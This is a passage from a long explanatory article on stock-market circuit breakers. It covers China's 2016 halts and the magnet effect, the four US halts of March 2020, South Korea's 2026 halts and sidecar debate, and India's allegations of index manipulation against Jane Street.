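Both of China's 5% falls went on to 7%, but this is only weak evidence that the breaker made them worse. Bloomberg counted 20 days between June and early September 2015, before China had a breaker, on which the CSI 300 rose or fell by 5%, and on half of them the move exceeded 7%. If a 5% fall has an even chance of reaching 7% without a breaker, two such falls would both reach it a quarter of the time.

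The speed of the second fall is better evidence. On Monday the index hovered around a 4% loss for hours, then fell from 5% to 7% in seven minutes of trading. On Thursday the same fall took about two minutes. UBS calculated that the last six minutes on Monday, about 4% of the day's trading time, accounted for 11% of its turnover in CSI 300 shares. Some of this could have been selling that had built up during the halt, but those orders should have come mostly at the reopening. Bloomberg found that turnover peaked in the final minute before the closure, which fits better with traders rushing to sell before the market closed.

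Academic studies of these halts mostly support the magnet effect. Wong, Kong and Li, in *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits*, offered evidence for it from share returns around the halts. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, concluded that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment to news and added to volatility.

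In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied futures on Chinese share indexes. As a halt approached, prices became no more likely to fall and volatility stayed stable, so there was no magnet effect by the usual measures. But sudden price jumps became significantly more likely. All three studies use data from the same two days, so they can't show how Chinese traders would have behaved after a few months under the rule.

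Chen and his co-authors examined American data over a longer period, using trades in E-mini S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached the nearest threshold, volatility and trading volume rose and further sharp falls became more likely, as their model predicts. Volatility also tends to rise in steep falls for other reasons, so this pattern alone does not show that the breaker was the cause. The exchanges' working group looked for a magnet effect in the American halts of March 2020 and found none.

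### Evidence from price limits on single shares

Most of the older research concerns daily price limits on individual shares, and its findings conflict. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reviews studies that found a magnet effect in Korea and in 439 Taiwanese shares, at both the upper and lower limits. It also cites a study of US government bond futures in which prices tended to turn back as they neared the limit, which economists call a cooling-off effect.

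Studies have disagreed about the magnet effect even in Chinese shares, according to *An empirical behavioural order-driven model with price limit rules* (2017). One found the effect at both the upper and lower limits. Another found it at the upper limit but little or none at the lower one. A third found that prices sped up towards the upper limit and cooled off near the lower one. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) supports a cooling-off effect, as its title indicates.

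These findings are only limited evidence about a market-wide halt. A share that has fallen by its 10% limit can still trade at that price if somebody will buy it, and an investor who needs cash can sell a different share. A market-wide halt removes both options, which gives her a stronger reason to sell early. There could therefore be a magnet effect in the index even if trading cools off near the limits of single shares.

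### An accurate reading that the rule had helped to cause

The bankers, traders and officials quoted in the press that week blamed the thresholds, the gap between them or the halts themselves. None of them claimed that the CSI 300 had been misread. The Shanghai exchange's figures of 5.38% and 7.21% exceeded the thresholds because there was a delay after the index crossed each one, which could make a halt late but could not trigger one by mistake.

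The CSI 300 fell 7% on both days, but part of the fall probably came from investors reacting to the rule. To that extent, the index was no longer an independent measure of how badly the market was doing. The size of this effect is unknown. Deng thought it was not the main cause of the fall, and the week's bad news would have lowered prices anyway, but the effect was still enough for the CSRC to give up the rule.

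The magnet effect depends on the features that make a circuit breaker hard to dispute. Everybody knows the threshold in advance, can watch the index approach it and knows what will follow. Investors would find it harder to anticipate halts made at officials' discretion, but they could question each one. Chen thinks a trigger based on price alone is "probably not a great idea" and wants regulators to look for direct signs of disorderly trading as well. Regulators would then have to decide what counts as disorderly, perhaps in the middle of a crash, and a trader who lost money could contest that decision far more easily than a 7% fall in an index.

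## The United States in March 2020: four halts in eight trading days

American exchanges kept their circuit breaker after China withdrew its own, and it did not halt trading for another four years. After COVID-19 reached the United States, the S&P 500 fell 7% below its previous close on four of the eight trading days from 9 to 18 March 2020, triggering a halt each time. These were the first American halts since October 1997 and the first under the 2012 rule.

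### The four halts

The figures in the table come from the MWCB Working Group, which studied the halts for the SEC. The falls are measured from the previous close.

| Date | Trading stopped | Reopening began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 9:49:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| Thursday 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9:50:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
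| Monday 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 9:45:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| Wednesday 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 1:11:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The first three halts came within six minutes of the opening because much of the fall had happened overnight. Each time, S&P 500 futures had already dropped to their overnight limit, then 5%. Before the halt of 9 March, Saudi Arabia had announced it would pump more oil, and the price of Brent crude had fallen as much as 30%. The halt of 12 March followed the declaration of a pandemic.

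On Sunday 15 March, the Federal Reserve cut its interest rate to nearly zero, but on Monday the index was down 7% one second after the market opened, before most of its stocks had gone through the opening auction on their listing exchange. It recovered somewhat during the day, then fell again in the last 35 minutes of trading, after President Trump said the virus might not be under control until July or August.

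The halt on 18 March was the only one in the middle of the day. Shares rose at first, began to fall at about 10:45 and took more than two hours to reach the threshold. They fell further after the market reopened, then regained almost half of the day's loss before the close.

### Checking the reading on 9 March

Simple arithmetic is enough to check the first halt. Ponczek and Hajric (2020), in *Market-wide stock trading halts 15 minutes after S&P 500 falls 7%*, reported that trading stopped with the index at 2,764.21 and that the 13% threshold was 2,585.96. An index that has fallen 13% stands at 87% of its previous close, so Friday's close must have been:

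2,585.96 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 2,972.37

The article's figure for the 20% threshold, 2,377.9, gives the same close. The 7% threshold was therefore:

2,972.37 × 0.93 ≈ 2,764.30

When trading stopped, the index had fallen 7.003% and was 0.09 points below this level. The article wrongly dates the breaker's previous use to December 2008, but its index figures are consistent with each other.

But the index lagged behind the market that morning. S&P Dow Jones Indices calculates it from the latest trade in each share, using the previous closing price for any share that has not yet traded that day. If shares that make up 60% of the index have opened 8% down and the rest have not traded, the index is down only 4.8%, although investors can see that the market has fallen further.

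Connault (2020), who worked at the exchange IEX, traced this lag on 9 March. At 9:30:01 the index was down 3.6%, and two seconds later it was down 5.6%. By then all 136 of its shares listed on other exchanges had traded, but only 200 of the 369 listed on the New York exchange had. The New York exchange opens some shares partly by hand, which can take minutes. Yum! Brands, which owns KFC, did not trade until after the halt. Connault calculated that with up-to-date prices for every share, the index would have crossed the threshold at 9:30:01, more than four minutes before it did. SPY, a large fund that holds the S&P 500 shares and trades like a share, had been down 7% since about 9:10.

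The official index understated the fall for four minutes, so somebody could have used these figures to dispute the reading. But old prices keep the index too high in a falling market, which delays a halt rather than causing a false one. A trader who wanted the halt cancelled would have gained nothing by pointing out that the market had fallen further. S&P had also published its method in advance. Connault treated the lag as a feature of the index and judged that the breaker had worked well.

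The same lag affected the halt of 16 March. Any shares that had not traded anywhere by 9:30:01 still counted at Friday's prices, so the others must have fallen by more than 7% on average. The index could move that quickly partly because S&P had started using prices from all the American exchanges together after a turbulent day in August 2015.

### Trades made after trading had stopped

Every listed share stopped trading promptly, but some options and futures did not. After the four halts, the options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that had come in too late, including about 4,800 on Nasdaq's options markets and about 180 on the New York exchange's. This was a small number for a market with about 900,000 options series. Nasdaq later removed the delay in its systems.

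The futures exchange in Chicago halted its contracts by hand about a minute after each breach. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in those minutes, and the exchange let all of those trades stand. An option purchase made 30 seconds after a halt would be canceled, even though a futures purchase made at the same moment would stand.

That complaint is reasonable, but it concerns how exchanges carry out the response. The options exchanges cancelled these trades under existing rules for obvious errors, and the time of the halt determined which trades were late. After the Flash Crash of 2010, by contrast, the exchanges chose the cut-off for cancelling trades when they already knew who had lost money.

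### How the exchanges judged their own rule

The Working Group compared the four days with January 2020, a calm month, and with the rest of the turbulent period from 24 February to 1 May. It looked first at how fast trading resumed, and found that every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. In Connault's data, the last to do so on 9 March was the property company UDR, which traded for the first time at 10:03:44, less than half a minute before the 15 minutes were up. Shares reopened fastest on 18 March, when all of them had been trading for hours before the halt and firms had already been through three halts.

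The second measure was the number of shares traded in auctions. If the halts had frightened buyers and sellers away, few shares should have traded in the reopening auctions. These auctions were smaller than ordinary opening auctions, but many stocks had already held an opening auction that morning. When the Working Group added the two together for the three morning halts, the total was about the same as in a normal January opening. This result is reassuring, but the test was not demanding. Before the opening on the four halt days, investors traded roughly five to nine times as many SPY shares as in January, so the auctions might have been expected to be larger too.

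The third measure, quote volatility, bears most directly on whether a halt calms the market. It is the percentage by which the midpoint between the highest price a buyer offers for a share and the lowest price a seller offers moves each second. These movements were unusually large on the halt days and became smaller after trading resumed. The study is inconsistent about how much smaller. According to its main text, volatility in shares settled at the level of the turbulent weeks around the halts, and only volatility in funds returned to nearly January levels. According to its conclusion, volatility returned to January levels across the whole market.

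The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), the order that made the rule permanent, explains why these figures cannot show that the halts worked. Three of the halts came so early in the day that there was almost no trading beforehand to compare with what followed. Prices of some smaller companies and funds seemed to swing more after the morning halts than in the first five minutes of the day, and some securities also became more volatile after the midday halt. The SEC did not blame the halts for this. Breakers are triggered rarely, and only when markets are already in turmoil, so it is hard to separate their effect from the turmoil's.

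No study could have removed this difficulty, because nobody can observe 9 March 2020 without a halt. The exchanges, with advisers from firms such as BlackRock, Citadel Securities and Morgan Stanley, were also assessing a rule they had written and operated. This matters more for their conclusion that the halts had calmed the market than for the reopening times, which anyone with trading data could check.

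### The case against a magnet effect

The Working Group also responded to the 2016 proposal to raise the first threshold to 10%. It argued that if the thresholds had been attracting prices, the index should have stopped near them. Instead, the index fell past 7% on all four days and reversed at four different levels, none of which was 7% or 13%. On 11 March it fell 6.07% and then recovered without reaching 7%. The one member who had also sat on the 2016 subcommittee agreed that the new evidence gave no reason for a change.

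This is a weak argument, because a magnet effect happens before a halt, and where prices settle an hour after the market reopens shows little about it. On three of the four days, the index reached the 7% threshold so quickly that there was little to observe beforehand. On 16 March it took one second. The slide of 18 March was long enough to study, but the Working Group did not examine whether selling sped up as the index neared a 7% fall.

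The evidence from the second threshold, a 13% fall, is no better. The index came closest to it on 16 March, when it was down as much as 12.18%. It was falling as the close approached that day, but a 13% fall after 3:25 p.m. would not have stopped trading, so investors selling in the last 35 minutes had no halt to sell ahead of.

March 2020 is evidence against the strongest version of the worry, that a 7% threshold would turn ordinary bad days into halts. From 1962 until the study, the S&P 500 had fallen that far during a day only 16 times. The effect is also probably weaker than in China, because an American investor caught by the first halt can usually sell again within half an hour. The 20% threshold, which closes the market for the day, is the most like China's. The index has never come near it under the present rule, and the Working Group drew no conclusion about it.

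### Why the exchanges kept the S&P 500

The exchanges also reconsidered using the S&P 500 as the metric, comparing it with six other indexes and two kinds of traded product, futures and funds. The table gives the Working Group's ratings. "Link to related products" covers how closely each option moves with the futures and funds tied to it and how easily investors can trade those products.

| Candidate | Companies | Link to related products | Public awareness | Breadth |
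|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 500 | Extremely high | High | High |
| Dow | 30 | Moderate | High | Low |
| S&P 100 | 100 | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Nasdaq-100 | 100 | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| Russell 1000 | 1,000 | High | Moderate | High |
| Russell 3000 | 3,000 | High | Moderate | High |
| Wilshire 5000 | 3,500 | Low | Low | High |
| E-mini S&P 500 futures | 500 | Extremely high | High | High |
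| Funds such as SPY | 500 | Extremely high | High | High |

The S&P 500 scored higher than every other index on these ratings. A wider index would cover more of the market, but on a bad day more of its shares might be paused or slow to open, so the index would be calculated partly from old prices. Shares in the S&P 500 almost always open with a trade.

E-mini futures and SPY scored as well as the index, and SPY showed the fall on 9 March more than 20 minutes before the index did. The Working Group rejected both because a product with its own buyers and sellers can briefly change price for reasons unrelated to the wider market. At 1:25 p.m. on 21 December 2020, for example, a burst of orders pushed SPY from about $365 to $378.46 and back to $367.50 in less than a second. A similar drop when the market was already falling could halt all trading by mistake. Exchanges can also pause a fund or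 a futures contract, which would leave the breaker with no current price to use. The exchanges preferred the index, even though it might be a few minutes late.

The choice makes the breaker dependent on one private company, whose index no regulator oversees. S&P Dow Jones Indices compares the results from its three data centres and can switch between them if a feed fails. The Working Group still called the calculation a "single point of failure", because no independent organisation maintained a backup. Having three centres protects against a power cut or a broken cable, but offers less protection against a mistake they share. If S&P entered the wrong number of shares for a large company, all three could publish the same wrong index, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

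S&P replied that it intended to have a separate organisation calculate the index as well. When the SEC made the rule permanent a year later, it still recorded this only as a commitment. A second calculation would also help settle any dispute over the reading, since a trader who suspected an error could compare the two figures.

### Doubts about halts just after the opening

The exchanges, regulators and trading firms had set up a task force on the breaker in late 2019. It met ten times in the first half of 2020, with about 45 people at each meeting. After the halt of 9 March, several members doubted that it made sense to stop trading so soon after the market opened. Some shares had not traded yet, and investors had known since the night before that prices would fall.

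The task force considered three ways to avoid such halts. The breaker could start at 9:45 instead of 9:30. It could have a higher threshold for the first 15 minutes. Or, if futures had already fallen 7% before the opening, the market could skip the first halt and stop only at 13%.

As more halts followed, the doubters changed their minds. By the Working Group's account, they had become familiar with the rule and come to value its "transparency, certainty, and simplicity". There were also practical arguments against starting the rule after the opening. The first minutes of trading are often the most volatile, so a delay would remove the protection when it might be most useful. In March everybody had hours of warning, but next time the news might break at 9:29. Every firm's software would also have to handle the exception.

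The account comes from the group that recommended keeping the rule, and people who have just prepared their systems for one rule have reason to dislike a new one. Still, the members chose a rule they could predict over one that suited each morning slightly better. The third option would have required somebody to decide which overnight futures prices counted as a 7% fall, adding a second measurement that people could dispute.

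In October 2020 the futures exchange widened its overnight limit from 5% to 7%. In March, futures had stuck at the 5% limit, so investors could not tell from them whether shares would open low enough to trigger a halt. At the same time, the exchange began reopening futures ten minutes into a halt, so that investors have a recent futures price to go by when shares reopen five minutes later.

### The record since 2020

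The 2012 rule was formally a trial for almost ten years. In July 2021 the New York Stock Exchange applied to make it permanent, but the SEC delayed approval, partly because the proposal had no plan for checking whether the thresholds still suited the market. The exchange added such a plan, along with a duty to take part in industry-wide tests, and the SEC approved the rule on 16 March 2022. Large trading firms must also take part in a test each year and report any halt messages their systems could not process.

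The breaker still does not cover trading outside regular hours. In March 2020, SPY's price moved by as much as 10% before 9:30, and on the 16th the index registered most of the weekend's losses in its first second. If exchanges lengthen the trading day, more investors will be able to trade through such a fall without a halt. Extending the breaker into the night would be difficult because S&P starts publishing its real-time index at 9:30, and an index built from the latest trades is less reliable when many shares trade rarely.

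The American breaker does not appear to have fired since 18 March 2020, even during the falls of November 2026. On 5 November the S&P 500 lost 4.36% and closed at 7,353.73, its largest daily fall since April 2025, according to *米国株が急落、S&P500は4.36％安 下落率は2025年4月以来の大きさ* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞. The previous close must have been about 7,689, which put the first threshold at about 7,151, about 200 points below the 5 November close.

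Friday 20 November was another bad day without a halt. The S&P 500 was down 2.2% at 1:44 p.m. (Associated Press, *U.S. stocks tumble, and the S&P 500 drops*, 2026) and closed down 3.7% (Associated Press, *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative*, 2026). That was little more than half the fall needed to trigger the breaker, even though Nvidia, one of the largest companies in the index, lost about 14% (Sinkewicz, *Wall Street suffers historic losses as Dow, S&P 500 plunge*, 2026). The index had now fallen for seven days in a row, its longest losing run since the start of the pandemic, and was more than 10% below its record of 6 October, but the losses from earlier days did not count towards a halt.

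AI shares fell sharply again on 4 December, but the S&P 500 lost only 1.47% and closed at 7,297.07, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The first circuit-breaker threshold for Monday 7 December is therefore about 6,786.

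## South Korea in 2026: ten halts and a dispute over their use

The American circuit breaker has fired on five days since 1988. The one on South Korea's main market fired ten times between March and November 2026, often enough to show how people treat a trigger that keeps going off.

### The Korean rule and its one-minute condition

Trading stops once the KOSPI's fall has stayed past one of the breaker's three thresholds (8%, 15% and 20%) for a full minute. An 8% fall halts the main market for 20 minutes, and a 20% fall closes it for the day, according to NewsTomato's *코스피 8% 급락에 서킷브레이커 발동…올해 들어 8번째* (2026).

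The one-minute wait, which the American breaker lacks, guards against a price that is wrong only briefly. Suppose one company makes up a quarter of an index that is already 4% down, and a mistyped order makes its shares trade 20% too low for ten seconds. The index falls about 5 more percentage points, to 9% down, and then recovers. Without the wait, the typing error would halt the whole market. This protection matters more in Seoul than in New York because two chipmakers, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, have so much influence on the KOSPI.

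Waiting also has a cost. Anyone watching the index can see that it is below the threshold and that a halt is at most a minute away unless prices recover, which gives sellers a reason to hurry (the magnet effect). And because the fall must last for a continuous minute, a small recovery can delay the halt. On 28 July trading stopped at 10:13:43 a.m. with the KOSPI at 6,213.51, down 542.24 points. The previous close was therefore 6,755.75, and the threshold was:

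6,755.75 × 0.92 ≈ 6,215.29

The index was less than two points below the trigger level. If it had been that close for the whole minute, a slightly higher Samsung share price at any moment would have restarted the count.

### Ten halts in eight months

Newspapers' counts of the year's halts differed by one at the end of July. NewsTomato, citing the exchange's notice, called the halt of 28 July the eighth of the year. A day later, The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) also called the halt of 29 July the eighth. Lee's *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (2026) confirms that trading stopped on both days, so the halt of 29 July was the ninth. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) counts the halt of 6 November as the tenth, which is right only if both July halts are included.

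The table lists the causes the press gave at the time. Those for the first five halts come from Herald Business (2026), and most of the others come from The Korea Times, which used the same headline for the 13 July and 29 July halts. Financial News' *Seven of 13 Circuit Breakers Hit This Year* (2026) dates the sixth halt to 7 July but gives no separate cause for it.

| Halt | Date in 2026 | Reported cause |
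|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 March | Conflict between the United States and Iran |
| 2 | 9 March | Jump in oil prices |
| 3 | 8 June | Fall in chip shares on fears of higher US interest rates |
| 4 | 23 June | Sell-off in US technology shares |
| 5 | 26 June | Investors taking profits on chip shares; worries about demand for memory chips |
| 6 | 7 July | – |
| 7 | 13 July | New strikes between the United States and Iran |
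| 8 | 28 July | Start of a two-day sell-off in technology shares |
| 9 | 29 July | Doubts about technology companies' spending on AI |
| 10 | 6 November | Fears that the Democrats' win in the US midterms would slow the building of AI data centres |

Korea introduced the breaker in 2000, and it fired six times on the KOSPI before 2026, so ten of its 16 halts came within about eight months. The table leaves out halts on KOSDAQ, the market for smaller companies, which has its own breaker. That breaker also fired on 4 March and again on 15 October, according to The Korea Times' *KRX issues buy-side sidecar amid KOSDAQ's sharp increase* (2026).

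The KOSPI does not appear to have had another halt since 6 November, but on 23 November it was down a little over 5% late in the morning, The Korea Times reported, and stood at roughly half its late-June level. The ten halts did not prevent that loss, but the rule was never meant to prevent such losses.

### What prices did after the halts

On 4 March the KOSPI was down 8.1% when trading stopped and 12% at the close, its largest one-day fall ever, according to MoneyWeek's *Stock market circuit breaker* (2026). On 23 June it again kept falling after the halt, from 8.07% down when trading stopped (NewsTomato, *코스피 8% 급락에 서킷브레이커…올해 네번째 발동*, 2026) to about 10% down at the close (김, *하루 만에 상승폭 다시 반납한 코스피… 올해만 5번째 서킷브레이커*, 2026). After the next two halts the market recovered part of its loss, closing between 5% and 6% down on 26 June and 4.9% down on 7 July.

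Trading also halted in Thailand on 4 March, and the exchange presented the halt as a success. The SET Index, Thailand's main share index, was down 8.01% when trading stopped but 5.58% at the close. The exchange's president, Assadej Kongsiri, said the pause had slowed the panic and given investors time to reassess the news, according to The Nation Thailand's *SET says circuit breaker cooled panic as oil shock hit Thai stocks* (2026). He also pointed out that no large company's shares had hit their daily price limit, which he took as a sign of orderly trading.

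The Korean halt on the same day makes his first claim hard to accept on this evidence. Both markets were reacting to the same war and stopped after almost the same fall, but Thai shares recovered by the close while Korean shares lost another four percentage points. The Thai recovery is therefore weak evidence that halts calm markets. Both closes probably had more to do with how exposed each market was. Korea depends heavily on imported oil, and its shares had risen by more than 50% in the first two months of the year, so investors had large profits to protect.

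Korean investors used to expect a rebound the day after a halt. The KOSPI rose on the next trading day after nine of the first twelve halts in its history, including a 9.6% rise after the halt of 4 March. After the halt of 7 July, it fell another 5.4%. These moves provide little evidence about the breaker's effect, because shares often rebound after a steep fall whether or not trading has stopped.

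### Leveraged funds and the regulator's response

Brokers blamed the frequent halts partly on a new kind of fund that returns a multiple of the daily change in one company's share price. South Korea allowed these funds on 27 May, and investors put large sums into those tied to Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix. Eight of the year's ten halts came after that date.

Such a fund has to trade in the direction the price has already moved. Suppose investors put 100 billion won into a fund that promises twice Samsung's daily change, so the fund holds a position worth 200 billion. If Samsung falls 10%, the fund loses 20 billion, which leaves the position worth 180 billion and the investors' money at 80 billion. To offer twice the next day's change, the fund needs a position of only 160 billion, so it must sell 20 billion won's worth after the price has dropped. After a rise it has to buy, which pushes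 the price up further.

Lee Jae-won, an analyst at Yuanta Securities, said that earnings and downgrades by foreign banks set off the July fall, and that these funds, derivatives and foreign selling amplified it. The timing alone is weak evidence that the funds contributed, because the two March halts came before the funds existed and chip shares were swinging sharply in other countries too.

The Financial Services Commission restricted the funds, but its measures did not change the 8% threshold or the length of the halt, and it does not appear to have proposed changing either. In *Financial Authorities Prepare and Announce Measures on Single-Stock Leveraged Products* (2026), published on 16 July, it suspended new listings of these funds, banned advertising for them, and raised the minimum deposit for new investments from 10 million won to 30 million, which must be in cash. From 19 August,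 new investors also had to complete a practice trading session, according to the Commission's *Strengthened Investor Protection Measures to Take Effect from August 19* (2026).

### The complaints about the sidecar

Most of the public argument in Korea was about the sidecar, a five-minute pause in program trading. It fired three times on the KOSPI in 2025 (Digital Today, 2026). *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026) reports that by late September 2026 it had fired 49 times on the KOSPI and 32 times on KOSDAQ. The previous KOSPI record was 26, during the 2008 financial crisis.

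A percentage threshold becomes easier to reach when prices swing more, although it does not become easier to reach as the index rises, as the old American thresholds in points did. Suppose daily moves follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2%. A move of 5% or more in either direction then occurs on about 3 of a year's 250 trading days. If the standard deviation doubles to 4%, the same move occurs on about 53 days. Real share prices have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, and the sidecar depends on futures prices during the day, but the example shows how a rule could go from firing about three times a year to about fifty without anyone changing it.

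Critics made several complaints:

- Frequent firing has weakened the signal. Seo Ji-yong (2026), a business professor at Sangmyung University, warned that investors would come to hear an alarm that rings every other day as everyday noise.
- Orders and information pile up during the five minutes, then reach the market together and set prices swinging again.
- Investors may rush to trade before the pause begins.
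- The present rules date from 2001, before high-frequency and algorithmic trading became common.
- The sidecar cannot distinguish a market in real trouble from one large program trade that has briefly pushed futures out of line with shares.

Park Kyung-bo (2026), a financial journalist, concluded that it was time to discuss abolishing the sidecar. Lee notes that the United States dropped its version in 1999, and that Hong Kong lets trading in a share continue within a narrow price band for five minutes after a sharp move.

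The Korea Exchange rejected abolishing the sidecar. It said the mechanism is meant to stop a shock in the futures market from spreading to shares, but that it was willing to improve the rules if necessary, according to 뉴스웨이's *"올해만 68번 울렸다"···30년 된 '사이드카' 무용론 확산* (2026). Shin Se-don, an emeritus professor of economics at Sookmyung Women's University, thought the critics were blaming the wrong thing. He said that the market had overheated, that some correction was inevitable, and that "no one said anything when the market was rising abnormally".

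The sidecar record gives his remark some support. According to figures in *Shock as SK Hanik Hits Daily Lower Limit* (Kim, 2026), 22 of the first 46 sidecars on the KOSPI, up to 6 August, fired on rises. If frequency were the whole problem, these 22 pauses should have drawn about as much criticism as the 24 on falls. But the complaints grew loudest at the end of July, after two days on which a sidecar fired, prices kept falling and the full circuit breaker followed.

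The sidecar's whole record looks better than those two days suggest. It can fire only once a day, so the 24 sidecars triggered by falls came on 24 different days. The KOSPI had nine full halts in the same period, so on at least 15 of those days the fall did not lead to a full halt. This doesn't show that the sidecar worked, since many 5% falls would have gone no further anyway, but the critics had no better evidence that it had failed.

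### Which complaints apply to the full halt

Some of the complaints also apply to the circuit breaker. Orders can pile up during its 20-minute halt as they can during a five-minute one, and investors have more reason to rush their trades before a halt to all trading than before a halt to program trades alone.

The complaint about algorithms applies less well to the breaker. The sidecar halts only program trades, a category that regulators defined when such trading was easier to separate from the rest, whereas the breaker stops every order, whether a person or a program placed it. On 6 November the breaker stopped trading at 9:03 a.m., three minutes after the market opened. The sidecar could not have been used then, because it cannot be triggered in the first five minutes of the day.

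The critics said little against the full halt itself. They cited it mainly as proof that the sidecar had failed, treating the halt as a serious event that a good safeguard would have prevented. Full halts also had less chance to become routine, since there were ten in 2026 compared with about fifty sidecars.

### Acceptance after repeated firing

None of the critics disputed that the KOSPI had fallen 8% or that futures had moved 5%, though the two triggers fired about sixty times in 2026 on the main market alone. The exchange gave the time of each halt to the second and the index to two decimal places, and any investor could check those figures against the prices on a screen. Newspapers disagreed in July about how many halts to count, but they relied on the same readings.

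The sidecar lost support because it fired repeatedly. In about seven months, Korea's sidecar went from an obscure safeguard to one that journalists wanted to abolish. American exchanges also gave up a sidecar that had been firing often. A trigger that fires this often can lose support even when nobody disputes its readings, and the full halt might have lost support too if it had fired fifty times.

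Small investors had a different complaint about officials' case-by-case decisions. In September, they objected that the government kept loosening, tightening and delaying its stock market policies, according to Financial News' *What tune are we supposed to dance to?* (2026). The government had added one restriction after another on leveraged funds, and had just postponed stricter delisting rules for failing companies by six months because the market was weak. Investors who had planned around the earlier announcements could blame the officials who changed them, whereas the 8% threshold had stayed the same through all ten halts.

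## India's Jane Street case: how hard it is to move an index on purpose

A trader who cannot dispute an index's level might still try to change it. In July 2025, India's markets regulator accused the American trading firm Jane Street of doing this. The case involves options, but a circuit breaker would be open to the same kind of attack.

### The order against the firm

The regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), issued a 105-page interim order on 3 July 2025. The National Stock Exchange circulated it to brokers as *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). Most of the order concerns the Bank Nifty, which then tracked 12 Indian banks. Traders could buy weekly options that paid out according to the index's closing value on the day they expired.

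SEBI alleges that on 15 expiry days the firm bought bank shares and futures in the morning, which held the index up, while placing much larger options bets that the index would fall. It then allegedly sold the shares and futures later in the day, which pushed the index down. On six other days, it allegedly traded heavily near the close to move an index's final value in its favour. On three of those six days, the index was the broader Nifty.

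Such a scheme can be profitable because the options market is far larger than the share market that sets the index. On 17 January 2024, turnover in Bank Nifty options, converted into the equivalent amount of shares, was 353 times the turnover in the 12 banks' shares. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, but only 4,675 traded the shares of all three of the largest banks, so most options traders took the index as given.

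### One day worked through

SEBI examined 17 January 2024 most closely because it was Jane Street's most profitable day in Bank Nifty options. The index had closed at 48,125 the day before and opened that morning at 46,574, after HDFC Bank, its largest member, reported disappointing results.

In the first eight minutes, Jane Street bought 5.7 billion rupees' worth (about $69 million at the time) of shares and futures in the six largest banks, which made up 88% of the index. The index rose 603 points, or 1.3%, to 47,177.

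The table gives SEBI's figures for the whole day. It shows the options position as the value of shares that would gain or lose as much as the options if the index moved slightly.

| Time | Alleged action | Billion rupees |
|---|---|---|
| 9:15 to 11:47 a.m. | Net purchases of bank shares and futures | 43.7 |
| 9:15 to 11:47 a.m. | Increase in options bets on a fall | 321.1 |
| 11:49 a.m. to 3:30 p.m. | Net sales of shares and futures | 53.7 |
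| Whole day | Loss on shares and futures | 0.6 |
| Whole day | Profit on options | 7.3 |

The index closed at 46,064. One of the options the firm bought was the right to sell the index at 47,000. It cost about 122 rupees at the end of the first eight minutes and was worth about 936 just before the close.

On these figures, the firm made about 12 rupees on options for each rupee it lost on shares and futures. SEBI treats the loss as the cost of moving the index. It argues that nobody would buy so many shares and sell them all within hours without some other purpose.

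### Did the purchases move the index?

The firm accounted for 15% to 25% of all purchases in most of the bank shares that morning. To show that these purchases raised prices, SEBI compared the price of each trade with that of the trade before it and summed the differences. For ICICI Bank, the differences added up to +1,653 rupees for the firm's purchases and −1,659 rupees for everyone else's trades, while the share price fell from 994 to 988 rupees.

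These totals can't measure how far Jane Street moved the price, because its score is larger than the price of the share itself. Suppose buyers are offering 100 rupees for a share and sellers are asking 101. One trader repeatedly buys at 101, and after each purchase somebody else sells at 100. After 1,000 rounds the buyer's score is about +1,000, although the price has stayed between 100 and 101. The method shows that Jane Street was willing to pay the sellers' price, as any impatient buyer would be.

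A different explanation is arbitrage between the options and the shares. According to *More than arb*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, option prices that morning implied an index level more than 500 points above the one implied by share prices. A firm that noticed this would buy the shares and bet against the index through options, as Jane Street did.

SEBI's own table of option prices supports this account of the first few minutes. Buying the right to buy the index at 47,000 and selling someone else the right to sell it at 47,000 amounts to agreeing to buy at that level. At the end of the first minute, the first option cost 479.90 rupees and the second brought in 144.90, so options traders were in effect pricing the index at:

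47,000 + 479.90 − 144.90 = 47,335

The index stood at 46,814, which was 521 points lower. Seven minutes later, the same calculation gave 47,187, 10 points above the index. The shares had risen and the options had become cheaper until prices in the two markets nearly matched, which is what arbitrage should produce.

But arbitrage doesn't explain the rest of the day as easily. The firm bought most of its shares and futures after those eight minutes, when the gap in SEBI's table had already closed, although it may have reopened later. A pure arbitrage also requires positions of equal size, and the firm's bets on a fall grew by more than seven times the amount it spent on shares and futures. A source in the Risk.net article claims that Jane Street was running parallel strategies. The firm could have been closing a price gap while also betting that bank shares would fall. That would explain the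 mismatch without any intent to move the index, but a manipulator could have made the same trades.

*Traders hedge on Jane Street manipulation claims*, also from Risk.net, found that market-makers sided with SEBI and bankers accepted the arbitrage explanation, but most people wanted more details before deciding.

### The defence and the present state of the case

SEBI ordered Jane Street to deposit 48.4 billion rupees (about $570 million, according to Fortune, 2025). This was the firm's alleged unlawful gain on the 21 days, without deducting its losses on shares and futures. SEBI also barred the firm from trading in India until it paid.

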